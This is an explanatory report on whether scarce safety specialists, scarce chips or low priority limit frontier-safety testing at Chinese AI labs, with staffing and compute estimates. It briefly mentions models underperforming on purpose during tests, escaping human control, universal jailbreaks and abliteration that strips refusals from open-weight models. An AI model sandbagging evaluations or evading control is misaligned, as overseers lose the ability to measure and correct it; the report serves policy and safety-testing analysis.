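# Small teams and scarce safety specialists at Chinese AI labs

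## What safety work at an AI lab involves

China's leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI) range from start-ups with a few hundred employees to internet companies with tens of thousands. Some of the strongest Chinese models come from the smaller companies, especially DeepSeek. Before releasing such a model, a developer can test whether it would help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and whether it acts in ways its operators cannot control. Among people who think Chinese labs test too little, many blame a shortage of AI chips, while others blame a shortage of people who know how to do the testing.

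### Frontier safety and content safety

Frontier safety is work to prevent the most capable models from causing extreme harm by helping with cyber, biological or chemical attacks or by escaping human control. For example, a team might place a new model inside an isolated copy of a company's computer network and test whether the model can find a flaw, write code to exploit it and reach the company's data without human help.

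Content safety work aims to keep a model's output within the law and state content rules, including rules on politically sensitive topics. China's national standard for this, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), has been in force since November 2025. It requires a provider to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 types of risk, and at least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be free of all 31. The provider must also keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords and update it weekly. Because refusing too much also counts as a failure, the standard requires a separate bank of at least 500 questions that the model should answer, some of them about China's political system and history.

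The first of the standard's 31 risks is incitement to subvert state power, and others include discrimination, defamation and leaking trade secrets. The list does not include helping someone build a weapon or a model escaping human control, though a catch-all entry for other illegal content might cover some cases of weapons help. A lab could therefore meet the standard in full without ever running a frontier-safety test. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax all helped draft the standard, so they are familiar with testing in general.

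The Chinese word *anquan* blurs the distinction because it means both "safety" and "security". The standard's drafters put "security" in its English title, while its American translators chose "safety" for most uses of the word. Sixth Tone, a Shanghai-based news site, explains one sense as human control over AI and the other as content security and cybersecurity. In Chinese usage the word has more often meant public safety and social stability, according to Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a set of observations from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. They saw signs that this was starting to change. A large *anquan* team reported by a Chinese company may therefore consist of content moderators, network-security staff, frontier-safety researchers or some mixture of them.

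### The tasks around a release

The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for the most advanced models describes frontier-safety work in unusual detail. Its English text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The Code sets a standard for developers and is not evidence of what any lab does, but it is a good guide to the labour involved. The tasks are, roughly in order: deciding which harms to test for, building the tests, drawing out the model's full ability, red-teaming, interpreting the results, fixing the model, monitoring it after release, and publishing the findings.

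Under the Code, developers must consider at least four harms: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. For each harm, they write scenarios describing how a model's abilities could cause it. A biological scenario might depend on whether a model can coach a novice through a laboratory procedure that normally takes years of practice. Writing it requires someone who knows the biology and someone who knows what models can do. A handful of people can do this work, and it needs almost no compute (the processing power of AI chips).

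A dangerous-capability evaluation is a structured test of whether a model can do something that would enable serious harm. The simplest kind is a set of questions with known answers. Tests that use a simulated network need much more software engineering, because a bug in the simulation can look exactly like a failure by the model. Human uplift trials, which compare people who have the model's help with people who do not, also need participants and supervision. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes the trade-off between automated tests, which are broad and repeatable but miss the back-and-forth of real misuse, and uplift trials, whose results depend on the choice of participants, tasks and time allowed.

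Building tests depends heavily on experience. The Code's indicative qualifications for evaluators are a relevant PhD or equivalent research or engineering record, authorship of a recognised evaluation method, or three years' work in a directly relevant field. A safety specialist, meaning someone who has designed or run frontier-safety research or evaluations, would usually qualify, but a general machine-learning engineer or a content moderator often would not. The Code also suggests at least 20 business days to design, debug, run and analyse most evaluations, which is a long time for a lab that releases a new model every few months. Building a test needs little compute, since the team only has to try out drafts of it.

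Safety tests take more work and compute when they include elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full ability so that a low score reflects the model and not a weak test. Evaluators give the model more time to reason, let it try again, rewrite the prompts and connect it to tools through extra software known as scaffolding. They may also fine-tune it, or train it further on a narrow set of examples. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of eight developers, gives examples such as flexible limits on the length of cyber tests, and biological and chemical tests scored on five attempts per question. Five attempts use roughly five times the compute of one. The effort should match what a real attacker could manage, which includes fine-tuning if the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and alter its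 trained parameters.

Elicitation also requires engineers who know the model well. Triolo, writing in Graylin and colleagues, argues that building frontier models gives an institution testing expertise that outsiders cannot easily copy, such as a sense of how a model responds to different settings or whether test questions have leaked into its training data. A small lab with excellent engineers may therefore be well placed to do elicitation even if none of its staff could have designed the test.

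Red-teaming means trying to make a model behave harmfully, to find weaknesses before others do. It can be done by people or, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes, by automated systems. Human red-teaming uses little compute but needs experts, such as virologists or professional penetration testers, who can tell a dangerous answer from one that only sounds dangerous. Automated attacks save labour but use more compute. Labs can hire much of this expertise, and they increasingly bring in third-party evaluators, which are outside organisations that test their models. These evaluators often get limited access and little time, as *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out.

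Someone then has to interpret the results. A model that fails a hacking task may lack the skill, or it may have refused, hit a software fault, or underperformed on purpose. Telling these apart requires reading long transcripts and rerunning doubtful cases. Successful attacks are also hard to interpret. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) objects that red-teaming exercises tend to stop once harmful content appears, and that reports rarely show what a motivated person could have done with an ordinary web search. Without that baseline, evaluators can't tell how much danger the model adds. Interpretation takes some compute for repeat runs but mostly judgement, and the field has few settled rules. Carnegie Endowment (2025), analysing China's national AI safety framework, described the science of measuring safety as relatively immature both in China and elsewhere.

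If the risk looks too high, the developer changes the model, usually in post-training, the training after the main run that shapes how a model behaves, including what it refuses. It can also remove hazardous material from the training data or put filters around the finished product. Machine-learning engineers can do most of this work using the specialists' findings, but it takes chips that would otherwise train the next model. The developer then has to test the model again after each fix, because a model that refuses a blunt request may still answer a disguised one. Releasing the model's weights openly makes the risk harder to reduce, because users can run the model on their own machines without the filters and train it to stop refusing.

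Monitoring continues indefinitely after release. A company that serves its own model can scan requests for signs of misuse, which takes compute in proportion to traffic and analysts to investigate what the scan flags. It can also pay outsiders to report weaknesses. The developer of an open-weight model can't see how it is used on other people's computers, so the Code suggests watching software repositories, public forums and known malware instead, which is slow and requires people who know what to look for.

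Publication comes last in this list, though it should accompany the model's release. Developers usually publish their findings in a system card or model card, a document that describes the model and how they tested it. Writing one takes almost no compute, but it takes time from the people who ran the tests, who must give enough detail for others to check the work without giving attackers instructions they could use. When a developer doesn't publish its findings, outside researchers can't tell whether it tested the model at all.

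The Code calls only for "adequate" staffing and compute, with no figure for either. The relative needs of different tasks are clearer than the totals. Elicitation, post-training fixes and monitoring a busy service use substantial compute, while choosing which harms to test for, designing the tests and interpreting the results depend much more on scarce experience.

### The developers

Five of the relevant companies are start-ups whose main business is building models. DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of a hedge fund. Its R1 model of January 2025 set off the largest one-day loss of market value in US history, at the chip maker Nvidia, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025). Graylin and colleagues report that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned and intends to keep its models open-weight. Moonshot AI, in Beijing, makes the Kimi models. Z.ai, still widely known as Zhipu, its earlier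 name, came out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM series. MiniMax, in Shanghai, develops language and video models along with consumer apps. Former Microsoft staff founded StepFun, also in Shanghai, in 2023; its models handle images and sound as well as text.

The other four are large platform companies that had established businesses before they developed AI models. Alibaba runs online shops and a cloud service, and its Qwen models are used around the world. ByteDance owns TikTok and makes the Doubao chatbot. Tencent owns the messaging app WeChat and develops the Hunyuan models. Baidu runs China's best-known search engine and makes the Ernie models, some of which it has released as open weights after years of keeping them closed. All four had legal, security and moderation departments long before they had chatbots. Those departments give them a base for content safety but do not by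 themselves make them better at frontier safety.

### Chips and the binding constraint

All nine companies work under American export controls. The United States began restricting China's access to the most powerful chips for training language models in October 2022, and it still bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) eased its stance on one class of older chip, Nvidia's H200 and its equivalents. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that export licences would be denied with case-by-case review. In November the government tightened access to chips in overseas data centres, which Chinese companies had been using to train models, according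 to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). Chinese chips are only a partial substitute; practitioners who spoke to Graylin and colleagues put Huawei's about two generations behind the leading ones. When chips are this scarce, testing a model takes computing time away from training the next one or serving customers. People, including some in the Chinese industry, therefore often attribute weak safety practice in China to the shortage of chips.

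Whether they are right depends on which input is the binding constraint, meaning the one whose shortage limits output so that more of anything else changes little. A lab that has a cyber evaluation ready but cannot get chip time to run it is short of compute. A lab where nobody has written the evaluation is short of people, and any new chips will go to other teams. At some labs, managers may not want to spend money on testing, in which case neither shortage explains much. The constraint can differ between tasks and companies, and it can change once a lab has dealt with its first shortage.

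More chips would improve a lab's safety testing only if they led to more than extra runs. A badly designed test repeated a thousand times gives a very precise score but still misses the danger.

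## The case that people are the limit

Nobody seems to have published a full argument that people, not chips, are the binding constraint on safety testing at lean Chinese labs. The case combines partial statements, mostly by people writing about something else. Together they amount to the bold claim that a small lab could receive all the chips it wanted tomorrow and still test its next model no better, because nobody there would have the time or experience to design the tests.

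Inferential Gap, a newsletter on China and AI, comes closest to arguing that people are the limit. *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026) treats hiring as an early test of whether Z.ai will act on its recent safety promises. An earlier post, from May 2026, discusses why Chinese companies invest so little in frontier safety. It describes lab employees as "working exhausting hours to build and sell better models", with little time to think seriously about extreme risks. It adds that research groups and philanthropists in the English-speaking countries built up a supply of people who wanted to work on safety, and that China has no comparable network. It recommends that foreigners offer ready-made safety tools, cheap consulting and help with red-teaming, all of which would save a lab skilled labour. But the post also attributes the low investment to scarce chips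 and weak incentives, and its author is unsure how much each of these factors matters.

The podcast host Nathan Labenz spent two weeks in China in July 2026. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, he reports a general impression that the big technology companies do more safety work than the start-ups, perhaps because they have "the luxury of paying for it". He also suggests that they have more to lose and a more mature institutional culture, but he could not identify the cause.

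These remarks don't explain how a shortage of people would reduce testing. There are four plausible mechanisms, and the evidence for them varies a good deal.

### The cost is similar for labs of any size

The tests a model needs depend on what it can do, not on how many people built it. If a 300-person lab and a 3,000-person lab release equally capable models, both need people to write the biological scenarios, build the simulated network and read the transcripts. The amount of work is largely the same for both, so it takes up about ten times as large a share of the smaller lab's workforce.

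Content safety is a similar case. According to ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*, China's internet regulator applies the same requirements to Alibaba and to a founding team of five, though they probably don't inconvenience large companies much. Start-ups that can't afford a compliance department can buy help instead. On the shopping site Taobao, ChinaTalk found a cottage industry of vendors offering AI testing services that match the regulator's requirements.

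Labs can also buy some frontier safety tests from vendors. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*, a sales page from an American security firm, advertises dozens of ready-made cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. A lab that rents one pays less than it would to build one, which weakens the argument from fixed costs wherever a suitable test is already for sale. Some Chinese labs may find it hard to buy from Western firms. The US government put Z.ai on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, in 2025, and Inferential Gap predicts that Western organisations will worry about the legal and reputational risks of working with the company.

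### Each release repeats the cost

A lab that releases one model a year can spread its testing over many months, but Chinese labs release models much more often. When Inferential Gap reviewed Chinese developers' latest release documents in late May 2026, Z.ai's newest model was GLM-5.1. By mid-August the company had released GLM-5.2 and announced GLM-5.3.

A minor version update can change a model's risk substantially. Z.ai produced GLM-5.3 by post-training alone, but it ranked first on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming software vulnerabilities. It also did much better than GLM-5.2 on two tests of exploiting vulnerabilities. Post-training can therefore make new safety tests necessary without the long, expensive training run that would once have given evaluators time to prepare.

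Z.ai first offered GLM-5.3 only through its own services and held back the weights for further safety testing, which Inferential Gap believes no Chinese developer had explicitly done before. The company's launch post indicated a delay of two weeks, half the minimum that the EU's Code of Practice suggests for most evaluations. The two periods are not strictly comparable, because Z.ai may have started testing before the launch, but two weeks leaves little time to design a new test if the first results are puzzling.

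Later releases should take less work to test than the first, because a lab can reuse its tests. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra describes regression testing, which means rerunning attacks that worked on earlier models to check that they no longer do. This takes little labour once the software exists, but it only covers known attacks, and a more capable model may be dangerous in new ways. Reusing tests therefore saves less work on a much more capable model, which needs testing most, than on a minor update.

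### Experience is hard to learn from papers

Much of the equipment for frontier-safety testing is easy to obtain. Shanghai AI Lab, a research institute, used Inspect, a software package from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), to analyse frontier risks in Chinese and foreign models, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. The article still calls Chinese risk evaluation "far more nascent" than comparable work in the United States and Britain. That judgement covers the whole Chinese field and is weak evidence about any one company, but it fits the idea that testing tools spread faster than the skill to use them.

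The skills in question are threat modelling (working out how a model's abilities could lead to harm), elicitation and the interpretation of results. AISI's hardest cyber range, Zero Energy, required all three. It imitates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. Earlier AISI ranges contained a planted weakness for models to find, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that Zero Energy had no planted route. The designers had to build a network secure enough to be a fair test, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that they used threat modelling and a security design review by experts.

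A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. AISI's staff recognised that the test had therefore measured what a model can do after an attacker has gained a foothold, not whether it can break in from outside. They plan to test the two starting points separately in the next version. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did not solve the range in any attempt, but AISI noted that it might have succeeded with more time, more text to work through or different prompts. A less experienced team could have taken the same score as proof that the model was safe.

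People can learn only part of this from published papers. Papers usually describe the method that worked and leave out the discarded drafts. In this field they also leave out details that would help an attacker, so the least public information is available about the most dangerous tests.

Experience may matter more for testing a model's safety than for training it, because mistakes in testing are harder to notice. DeepSeek became one of the world's best-known AI developers while hiring many people with little experience, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that it "hires on ability, not experience". If gifted graduates can learn to train a leading model from papers and practice, they can presumably learn to test one. However, an engineer who makes a mistake in training usually sees the model's scores fall and looks for the cause, while an evaluator who builds a weak test for dangerous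 abilities sees a low score, which looks like good news. A team without anyone who has been misled this way before may never find out that the test was weak.

Job advertisements offer some indirect evidence on experience. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) compares the requirements of six Chinese companies with those of leading American labs. For technical posts, the American labs asked for a minimum of 5.5 years of previous work on average, and the Chinese companies asked for 1.6. Part of the gap arises because the researchers counted campus recruitment as requiring no experience. Among postings that gave an explicit figure, the averages were 5.5 and 3.4 years.

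A typical new hire at a Chinese lab might therefore lack the three years of relevant work that the Code suggests for evaluators, though a strong graduate could qualify through research instead. The figures from Wu and colleagues make a shortage of experienced evaluators more plausible, but they don't measure it, because they cover what companies ask for in technical jobs generally rather than whom they hire for safety jobs.

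### Safety hires displace capability hires

Suppose a lab has room for 20 new technical staff this year. Many of the people who could do elicitation well could also improve the model's coding, because both jobs require a close understanding of the model. If the lab assigns one of them to safety, the coding team doesn't get that person. A large company faces the same choice but has other people who can do the coding work, whereas in a small lab one engineer may be responsible for an entire part of the system.

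Competition makes this sacrifice look larger. Labenz describes the Chinese start-ups as mostly racing to catch up and stay relevant. Inferential Gap argues that companies which see themselves as behind, and which doubt that current models are very dangerous, will naturally put scarce compute into capabilities. The same reasoning applies to scarce engineers. DeepSeek had 47 open job postings when Wu and colleagues collected their data in June 2026, so a safety team of a dozen would have equaled about a quarter of its openings.

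This is the least convincing of the four mechanisms, because companies choose how many people to employ. A lab with enough money can hire for both capability and safety work. If it stays small because its founders like small teams, and then gives every post to capability work, the shortage of safety staff results from its priorities.

Z.ai could provide a test of whether people are the limit. It recently raised about US$4 billion by selling new shares, and its co-founder Tang Jie announced plans to commit resources on the order of 10 billion yuan (about US$1.5 billion) to interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour. Money should not prevent the company from recruiting. If it advertises many safety posts and can't fill them, that would be good evidence of a shortage of people, but if it never advertises them, the explanation is its managers' decisions.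 Interpretability research also uses chips, so much of the money could go on those, in which case the announcement would be little evidence of the company's plans for staffing.

### A simple model

A short formula makes the claim about people and chips more exact:

testing done = min(L/a, C/b)

A lab has L units of specialist labour and C units of compute, and each evaluation needs a units of labour and b units of compute. The lab could complete L/a evaluations if compute were unlimited, and C/b if labour were unlimited. It completes whichever number is smaller.

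Suppose one evaluation takes 24 person-weeks of specialist labour and 1,000 chip-hours. A lab has 48 person-weeks and 10,000 chip-hours for testing in one quarter. Its staff can manage two evaluations (48/24) and its chips could support ten (10,000/1,000), so it completes two. If the lab doubled its chip-hours, it would still complete two. If it found another 24 person-weeks of specialist labour, it would complete three.

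Whenever L/a is smaller than C/b, the result is L/a, and C has no effect. Extra chips help only once the lab has enough specialists to keep its existing chips busy, which in this example would take 240 person-weeks a quarter. Conversely, a lab with the same staff but only 1,000 chip-hours would complete one evaluation, and hiring more specialists would not change that.

The formula's main weakness is that it treats a and b as fixed. In practice, labour and compute can partly replace each other. For example, automated attacks can do some of the work of human red-teamers. OpenAI reports that it used "intensive automated red-teaming" to find universal jailbreaks, attacks that defeat a model's refusals across many requests.

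Changing the method can change which input is scarce. Suppose that automation cuts the labour for one evaluation from 24 person-weeks to 16 but raises the compute from 1,000 chip-hours to 4,000. The lab completes more evaluations than before, but it now has enough staff for three a quarter and only enough chips for two and a half. With 12,000 chip-hours a quarter, it could complete all three. A lab that seemed short of people would therefore benefit from more chips, if it had the automation software and knew how to use it.

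It is uncertain how far such replacement can go. An experienced tester can also save compute by choosing the few attacks worth trying. But someone has to judge which results are dangerous, and extra chips are a poor substitute for that judgment. The formula is most accurate for tasks such as threat modelling, where people and compute are hard to substitute for each other, and least accurate for routine red-teaming.

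It also treats all specialists as interchangeable. A lab with four cybersecurity experts and no biologist may have spare labour in cybersecurity and none in biology. Because the formula counts evaluations regardless of quality, a careless team that finishes ten would look better than a careful one that finishes two.

### An illustrative staffing budget

Developers seldom publish how many people worked on a round of testing or for how long, so any estimate of the burden has to rest on assumptions. The following figures are illustrative and do not describe any real lab.

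Suppose a lab tests each new model in six risk areas, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control, and three people work on each area for eight weeks. Each release then takes 6 × 3 × 8 = 144 person-weeks, and four releases a year take 576. If each employee works 46 weeks a year, that is about 12.5 full-time staff, or about 4 per cent of a 300-person lab and 0.4 per cent of a 3,000-person company.

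The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Person-weeks a year | Full-time staff | Share of 300 people | Share of 3,000 people |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Base case | 576 | 12.5 | 4.2% | 0.4% |
| Four risk areas, two people each, four weeks | 128 | 2.8 | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Later releases need a third of the first one's labour | 288 | 6.3 | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Eight releases a year | 1,152 | 25.0 | 8.3% | 0.8% |
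| Five people per area, ten weeks | 1,200 | 26.1 | 8.7% | 0.9% |

The lightest version uses the Code's four minimum harms and its suggested minimum of 20 business days. A lab could do this with three people. The heaviest version would need 26, equal to almost 9% of the staff at a 300-person company.

The annual averages understate the number of people needed at peak times. If all six areas are tested in parallel during the eight weeks before a release, the base case requires 18 people at once, or 6 per cent of the smaller lab. A permanent team of 12.5 would need about eleven and a half weeks to do the same work. That is all the working time between quarterly releases, so the team would have no time to build better tests or investigate a strange result. The percentages would also be higher if they excluded sales, legal and administrative staff. If only half of the 300 people did technical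 work, the team of 12.5 would be about 8 per cent of them.

Thirteen posts would be a significant but possible sacrifice for a 300-person lab, and a lab that reuses its tests could manage with fewer. Headcount alone therefore can't explain why a small lab would do no frontier-safety testing at all. The case that people are the limit is stronger if suitable people are rare, because a lab willing to create the 13 posts might still be unable to find anyone who had done the work before.

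### What one hard test cost

The Zero Energy cyber range allows a rough comparison of labour and compute for a single test. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 of its runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*), so 12 runs at that price would cost about $2,000. The older GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per run, and at that price its 11 completed runs would cost less than $5,000.

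Building the range took much more work. Constantin reports that AISI, working with SpecterOps, took five months to design, build and secure it, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI then tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days in November. The five months are elapsed time, so they don't give a labour cost directly. But one engineer working throughout at an assumed $2,000 a week would have cost about $43,000, as much as about 250 median runs, and the real team was presumably larger.

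Some press coverage contrasted the five months spent building the test with the model's fastest run of about five hours. As Thesis9 points out, this doesn't measure AI against human hackers, because building a test and passing it are different tasks. But a lab planning its budget would count both as costs, and nearly all of the cost here was skilled labour.

A lab can build a range once and test many models on it. How much labour this saves depends on how long the range remains difficult. AISI had expected Zero Energy to remain difficult for considerably longer, but two models solved it the first time it was used. AISI still plans to use it to check whether other developers' models have reached the same level, but somebody will have to build a harder range to measure anything more capable than GPT-6.2 Astra. Rapid progress in AI therefore shortens the useful life of tests, and replacing them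 takes more specialist labour.

The low running cost also calls for some caution, because the $168 is for a successful run by a very capable model. One success shows that a model can do the task, but a failure is informative only if testers have tried seriously to elicit the ability. A Chinese lab whose model is some way behind the leaders would see more failures, and might need far more compute to be confident that they reflect the model's real limits. Zero Energy shows that a demanding test can be cheap to run once specialists have built it, but a lab that has to prove its model cannot pass may still run short of chips.

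## Two rival explanations: too few chips and low priority

Several people in China's AI industry have told foreign visitors that American chip controls leave labs with too little compute to test their models properly. Some of the same visitors give a different explanation, that hardly anyone with power over the labs asks for more testing. Either could explain why a company that could easily find specialists has a small safety team.

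### What the industry says about chips

In his part of a report with colleagues, Alvin Wang Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, describes conversations at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Several of the people he met argued that compute restrictions undermine safety by leaving labs with fewer resources for testing and evaluation. Some said that if the US government really cared about safety, it would let China have more compute, because labs short of resources are more likely to cut corners.

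Inferential Gap takes the argument seriously. It points out that some Western critics attack Chinese companies for weak safety practices while supporting export controls that make safety work harder, and that they rarely acknowledge the tension. As one possible remedy, it suggests giving a few organisations tightly controlled access to shared computing facilities, perhaps outside China, solely for frontier-safety evaluations. It notes that someone would have to work out how to verify what the chips were being used for.

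### Safety work that needs a lot of compute

Testing an agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself, can take a lot of compute because one failed attempt is weak evidence that the model can't do a task. If a model succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts, the chance that it fails n independent attempts in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers therefore need to see 29 failures and no successes to be 95 per cent confident that the success rate is below 10 per cent, and about 300 failures and no successes to be equally confident that it is below 1 per cent.

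GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on AISI's Zero Energy range had a median price of $168, so 300 attempts at that price would cost about $50,000. A lab that did this for ten tasks, using both the normal model and a version with its refusals removed, and repeated everything after one round of fixes would spend about $2 million. That is little compared with the US$4 billion that Z.ai recently raised, but money isn't quite the right measure, because in the weeks before a release a lab may have no spare chips and no way to rent more.

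Safety post-training runs on the same clusters as capability work. Engineers score the model's answers to many dangerous and harmless requests, adjust its parameters and repeat. They then rerun the ordinary benchmarks to check that the model hasn't become worse at coding or maths. Developers of open-weight models depend on this work more than other developers do. On its own servers, Z.ai runs GLM-5.3 with a classifier and a monitor that reads the model's reasoning. Neither protects a copy that someone else runs, so for the published weights the company relies on what it calls "deep safety alignment" in the model itself.

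Monitoring a busy service can also take a lot of compute. Inferential Gap gives the example of OpenAI's Safety Reasoner, which applies the company's safety policies while its products are in use and accounts for up to 16 per cent of the total compute associated with some launches. That figure is a maximum from a much richer company and covers monitoring live traffic, so it is little help in estimating how much compute a lab needs to find out whether a model is dangerous.

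Interpretability research takes more computing power on larger models. Researchers have to run the whole model while recording its internal activity, and they often train additional networks to interpret the recordings. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Cognitive Revolution. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 2.8 terabytes, so a researcher would need about 20 Nvidia H200 chips, with 141 gigabytes of memory each, just to load it. A team can learn the methods on a small model with a single chip, but it can't be sure its findings will apply to a large one.

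### How a chip shortage becomes a staff shortage

Graylin also describes how the controls take up engineers' time. Developers write most AI software for Nvidia's chips, using the company's programming platform, CUDA. To move a model to Huawei's Ascend chips, engineers have to replace or rewrite the low-level routines that do the model's arithmetic and divide the work among a larger number of weaker chips. They also have to find out why the same model gives slightly different answers on the two systems. They may have to repeat much of this work when the model design changes.

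Some labs have more of this work than others. Triolo reports in Graylin and colleagues that Z.ai has trained a version of GLM-5.2 on Ascend chips, and he thinks the company can now afford a serious programme to adapt selected models to run on both Ascend and Nvidia chips. He expects Moonshot to keep its largest training runs on Nvidia chips as long as it can get them, partly because its researchers are more productive with them.

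The effect on testing can be large even when the number of chips stays the same. The lab in the earlier example had 10,000 chip-hours for testing and 48 person-weeks of labour, enough for two evaluations. If adapting a model to Huawei's chips takes 24 of those person-weeks, the lab can complete only one evaluation and leaves 9,000 chip-hours unused. An outsider would see a shortage of staff, although the original cause was a shortage of Nvidia chips.

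This complicates the claim that a lab short of people would gain nothing from more chips. More Nvidia hardware could free engineers for other work, but more Huawei hardware could occupy them for months. Triolo expected more domestic clusters to become available by the end of 2026, which might ease the compute shortage while worsening the shortage of engineers.

It is unclear how much safety work labs lose in this way. Graylin gives no figure for the hours spent on domestic chips and doesn't suggest the engineers would otherwise have been testing for dangerous abilities. Their skills would be most useful for elicitation and post-training. Adapting software to Huawei's chips doesn't take up a virologist's time or stop a lab from hiring one. A lab that no longer had to adapt software might move the engineers to its next model.

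### How strong is the evidence about chips?

The people making this argument have an interest in looser controls. Graylin reports that his Chinese contacts most often wanted Washington to remove companies from sanctions and export-control lists. Others wanted access to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips. Alibaba and Tencent are lobbying against their own designations. An appeal to safety is useful to such efforts because it gives American officials a reason to help a competitor.

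The argument could still be true, but it needs better support than the word of unnamed people at a conference. A lab could publish a test plan that marks the cancelled tests, or explain in a model card that it ran ten attempts per task because it could not spare the chips for a hundred. Neither Graylin nor Inferential Gap identifies a lab that dropped a particular test for lack of compute.

The closest thing to an example comes from Moonshot. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* describes a conversation between the start-up's technicians and a writer who toured Chinese AI companies with a group of foreign specialists in 2026. The technicians called AI safety research "overrated" and saw little need to study the dangers of superintelligence, given the company's limited compute. But they were talking about much more powerful future systems, not about testing the current model.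 People who consider the research overrated might also neglect it even if they had all the chips they wanted.

The group found that every lab it visited, including those with significant compute, tended to leave such problems for later. It usually met only a few people at each company, all trying to make a good impression, so these conversations are weak evidence about any one lab. If anything, though, employees in that position would probably exaggerate their interest in safety.

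Some developers outside China also test very little. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai an F for risk assessment. The French company Mistral also received an F. The American company xAI received a D-minus, and one reviewer found "gaping holes" in its assessment. Neither Mistral nor xAI faces the chip restrictions that apply to Chinese labs. The grades average the judgements of seven experts who relied heavily on public documents, so a company may lose marks for tests it ran but never published. Even so, a company can evidently neglect testing without being short of chips.

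Much of the missing work also requires very little compute, which is the best argument that the labs are limited by people rather than chips. For example, users can disable an open-weight model's refusals with abliteration, a technique that suppresses the internal patterns associated with refusing and needs little compute and no retraining. Inferential Gap describes it as best practice for open-weight releases to test the model after plausible modifications of this kind. Z.ai did not state whether its evaluation of GLM-5.3 would include this step. Even a small set of such tests would be informative, and a lab that can train a leading model has enough chips to run it.

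The reply is less convincing for long agent runs. A lab with excellent testers but very few chips could design a good cyber evaluation, see its model fail five times, and still not know whether the model would succeed on the fiftieth attempt.

### Safety as compliance

The alternative explanation concerns labs' incentives. Graylin concludes that leading Chinese labs generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority of their own. Developers follow the government's rules and already find them burdensome.

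A company with this attitude hires only enough people to satisfy the rules. Chinese content rules give it plenty of work, but Inferential Gap notes that they don't require a frontier-safety framework (a company's written plan for managing extreme risks) or a dangerous-capability evaluation. They also cover only services offered to the public, not models that a company uses internally or weights that it uploads to a public platform. A manager who wanted to hire six biosecurity and cyber specialists could not cite a legal requirement to justify the posts.

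Julia Chen, the newsletter's author, has spent most of her career in China's AI sector, according to her Roots of Progress profile, *Julia Chen*. She compares the incentives in China with those in English-speaking countries, where a poor safety record can bring public criticism and make it harder for a lab to recruit. Campaigners there also helped pass frontier-safety laws in California and New York. Chinese labs face little comparable pressure from their employees or from civil society.

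Many people at the labs are also unconvinced that the danger is real. Chen cites a survey in which 83 per cent of people in China agreed that AI has more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 42 per cent in the United States. Some researchers at Chinese companies and universities told her that catastrophe was far-fetched, or that the government would step in if models became dangerous enough. She cautions that she spoke to only a few people, who may not be typical.

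Labs that trail the leaders have another reason to put off testing. In The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz compares the Chinese start-ups with Meta a few years ago, when it was publishing the weights of its Llama models. He says Meta reasoned that stronger models from OpenAI and Anthropic had been available for about a year without causing a disaster, so a weaker model was unlikely to cause one. He suspects that some Chinese labs think the same way. This reasoning would lead a lab to test less however many chips or specialists it had. The reasoning is less reassuring for an open-weight model because users can remove its protections.

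Evidence about investors is thinner. According to Inferential Gap, Z.ai advertised in its prospectus that it was the only Chinese AI company to have signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Z.ai's managers evidently thought that a reputation for safety would help sell shares. The prospectus does not show whether any investor asked how many people were doing the promised work.

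Official interest in extreme risks is growing, but from a low base. A major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of advanced AI but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. At the 2026 Shanghai conference, President Xi Jinping called for faster improvement in safeguards against loss of control. A speech creates jobs at a lab only if regulators turn it into requirements, which they have shown they can do. In April 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other institutions ordered companies, universities and research institutes to set up AI ethics committees to review projects, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. But a company can comply without employing anyone who can test a model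 for dangerous abilities.

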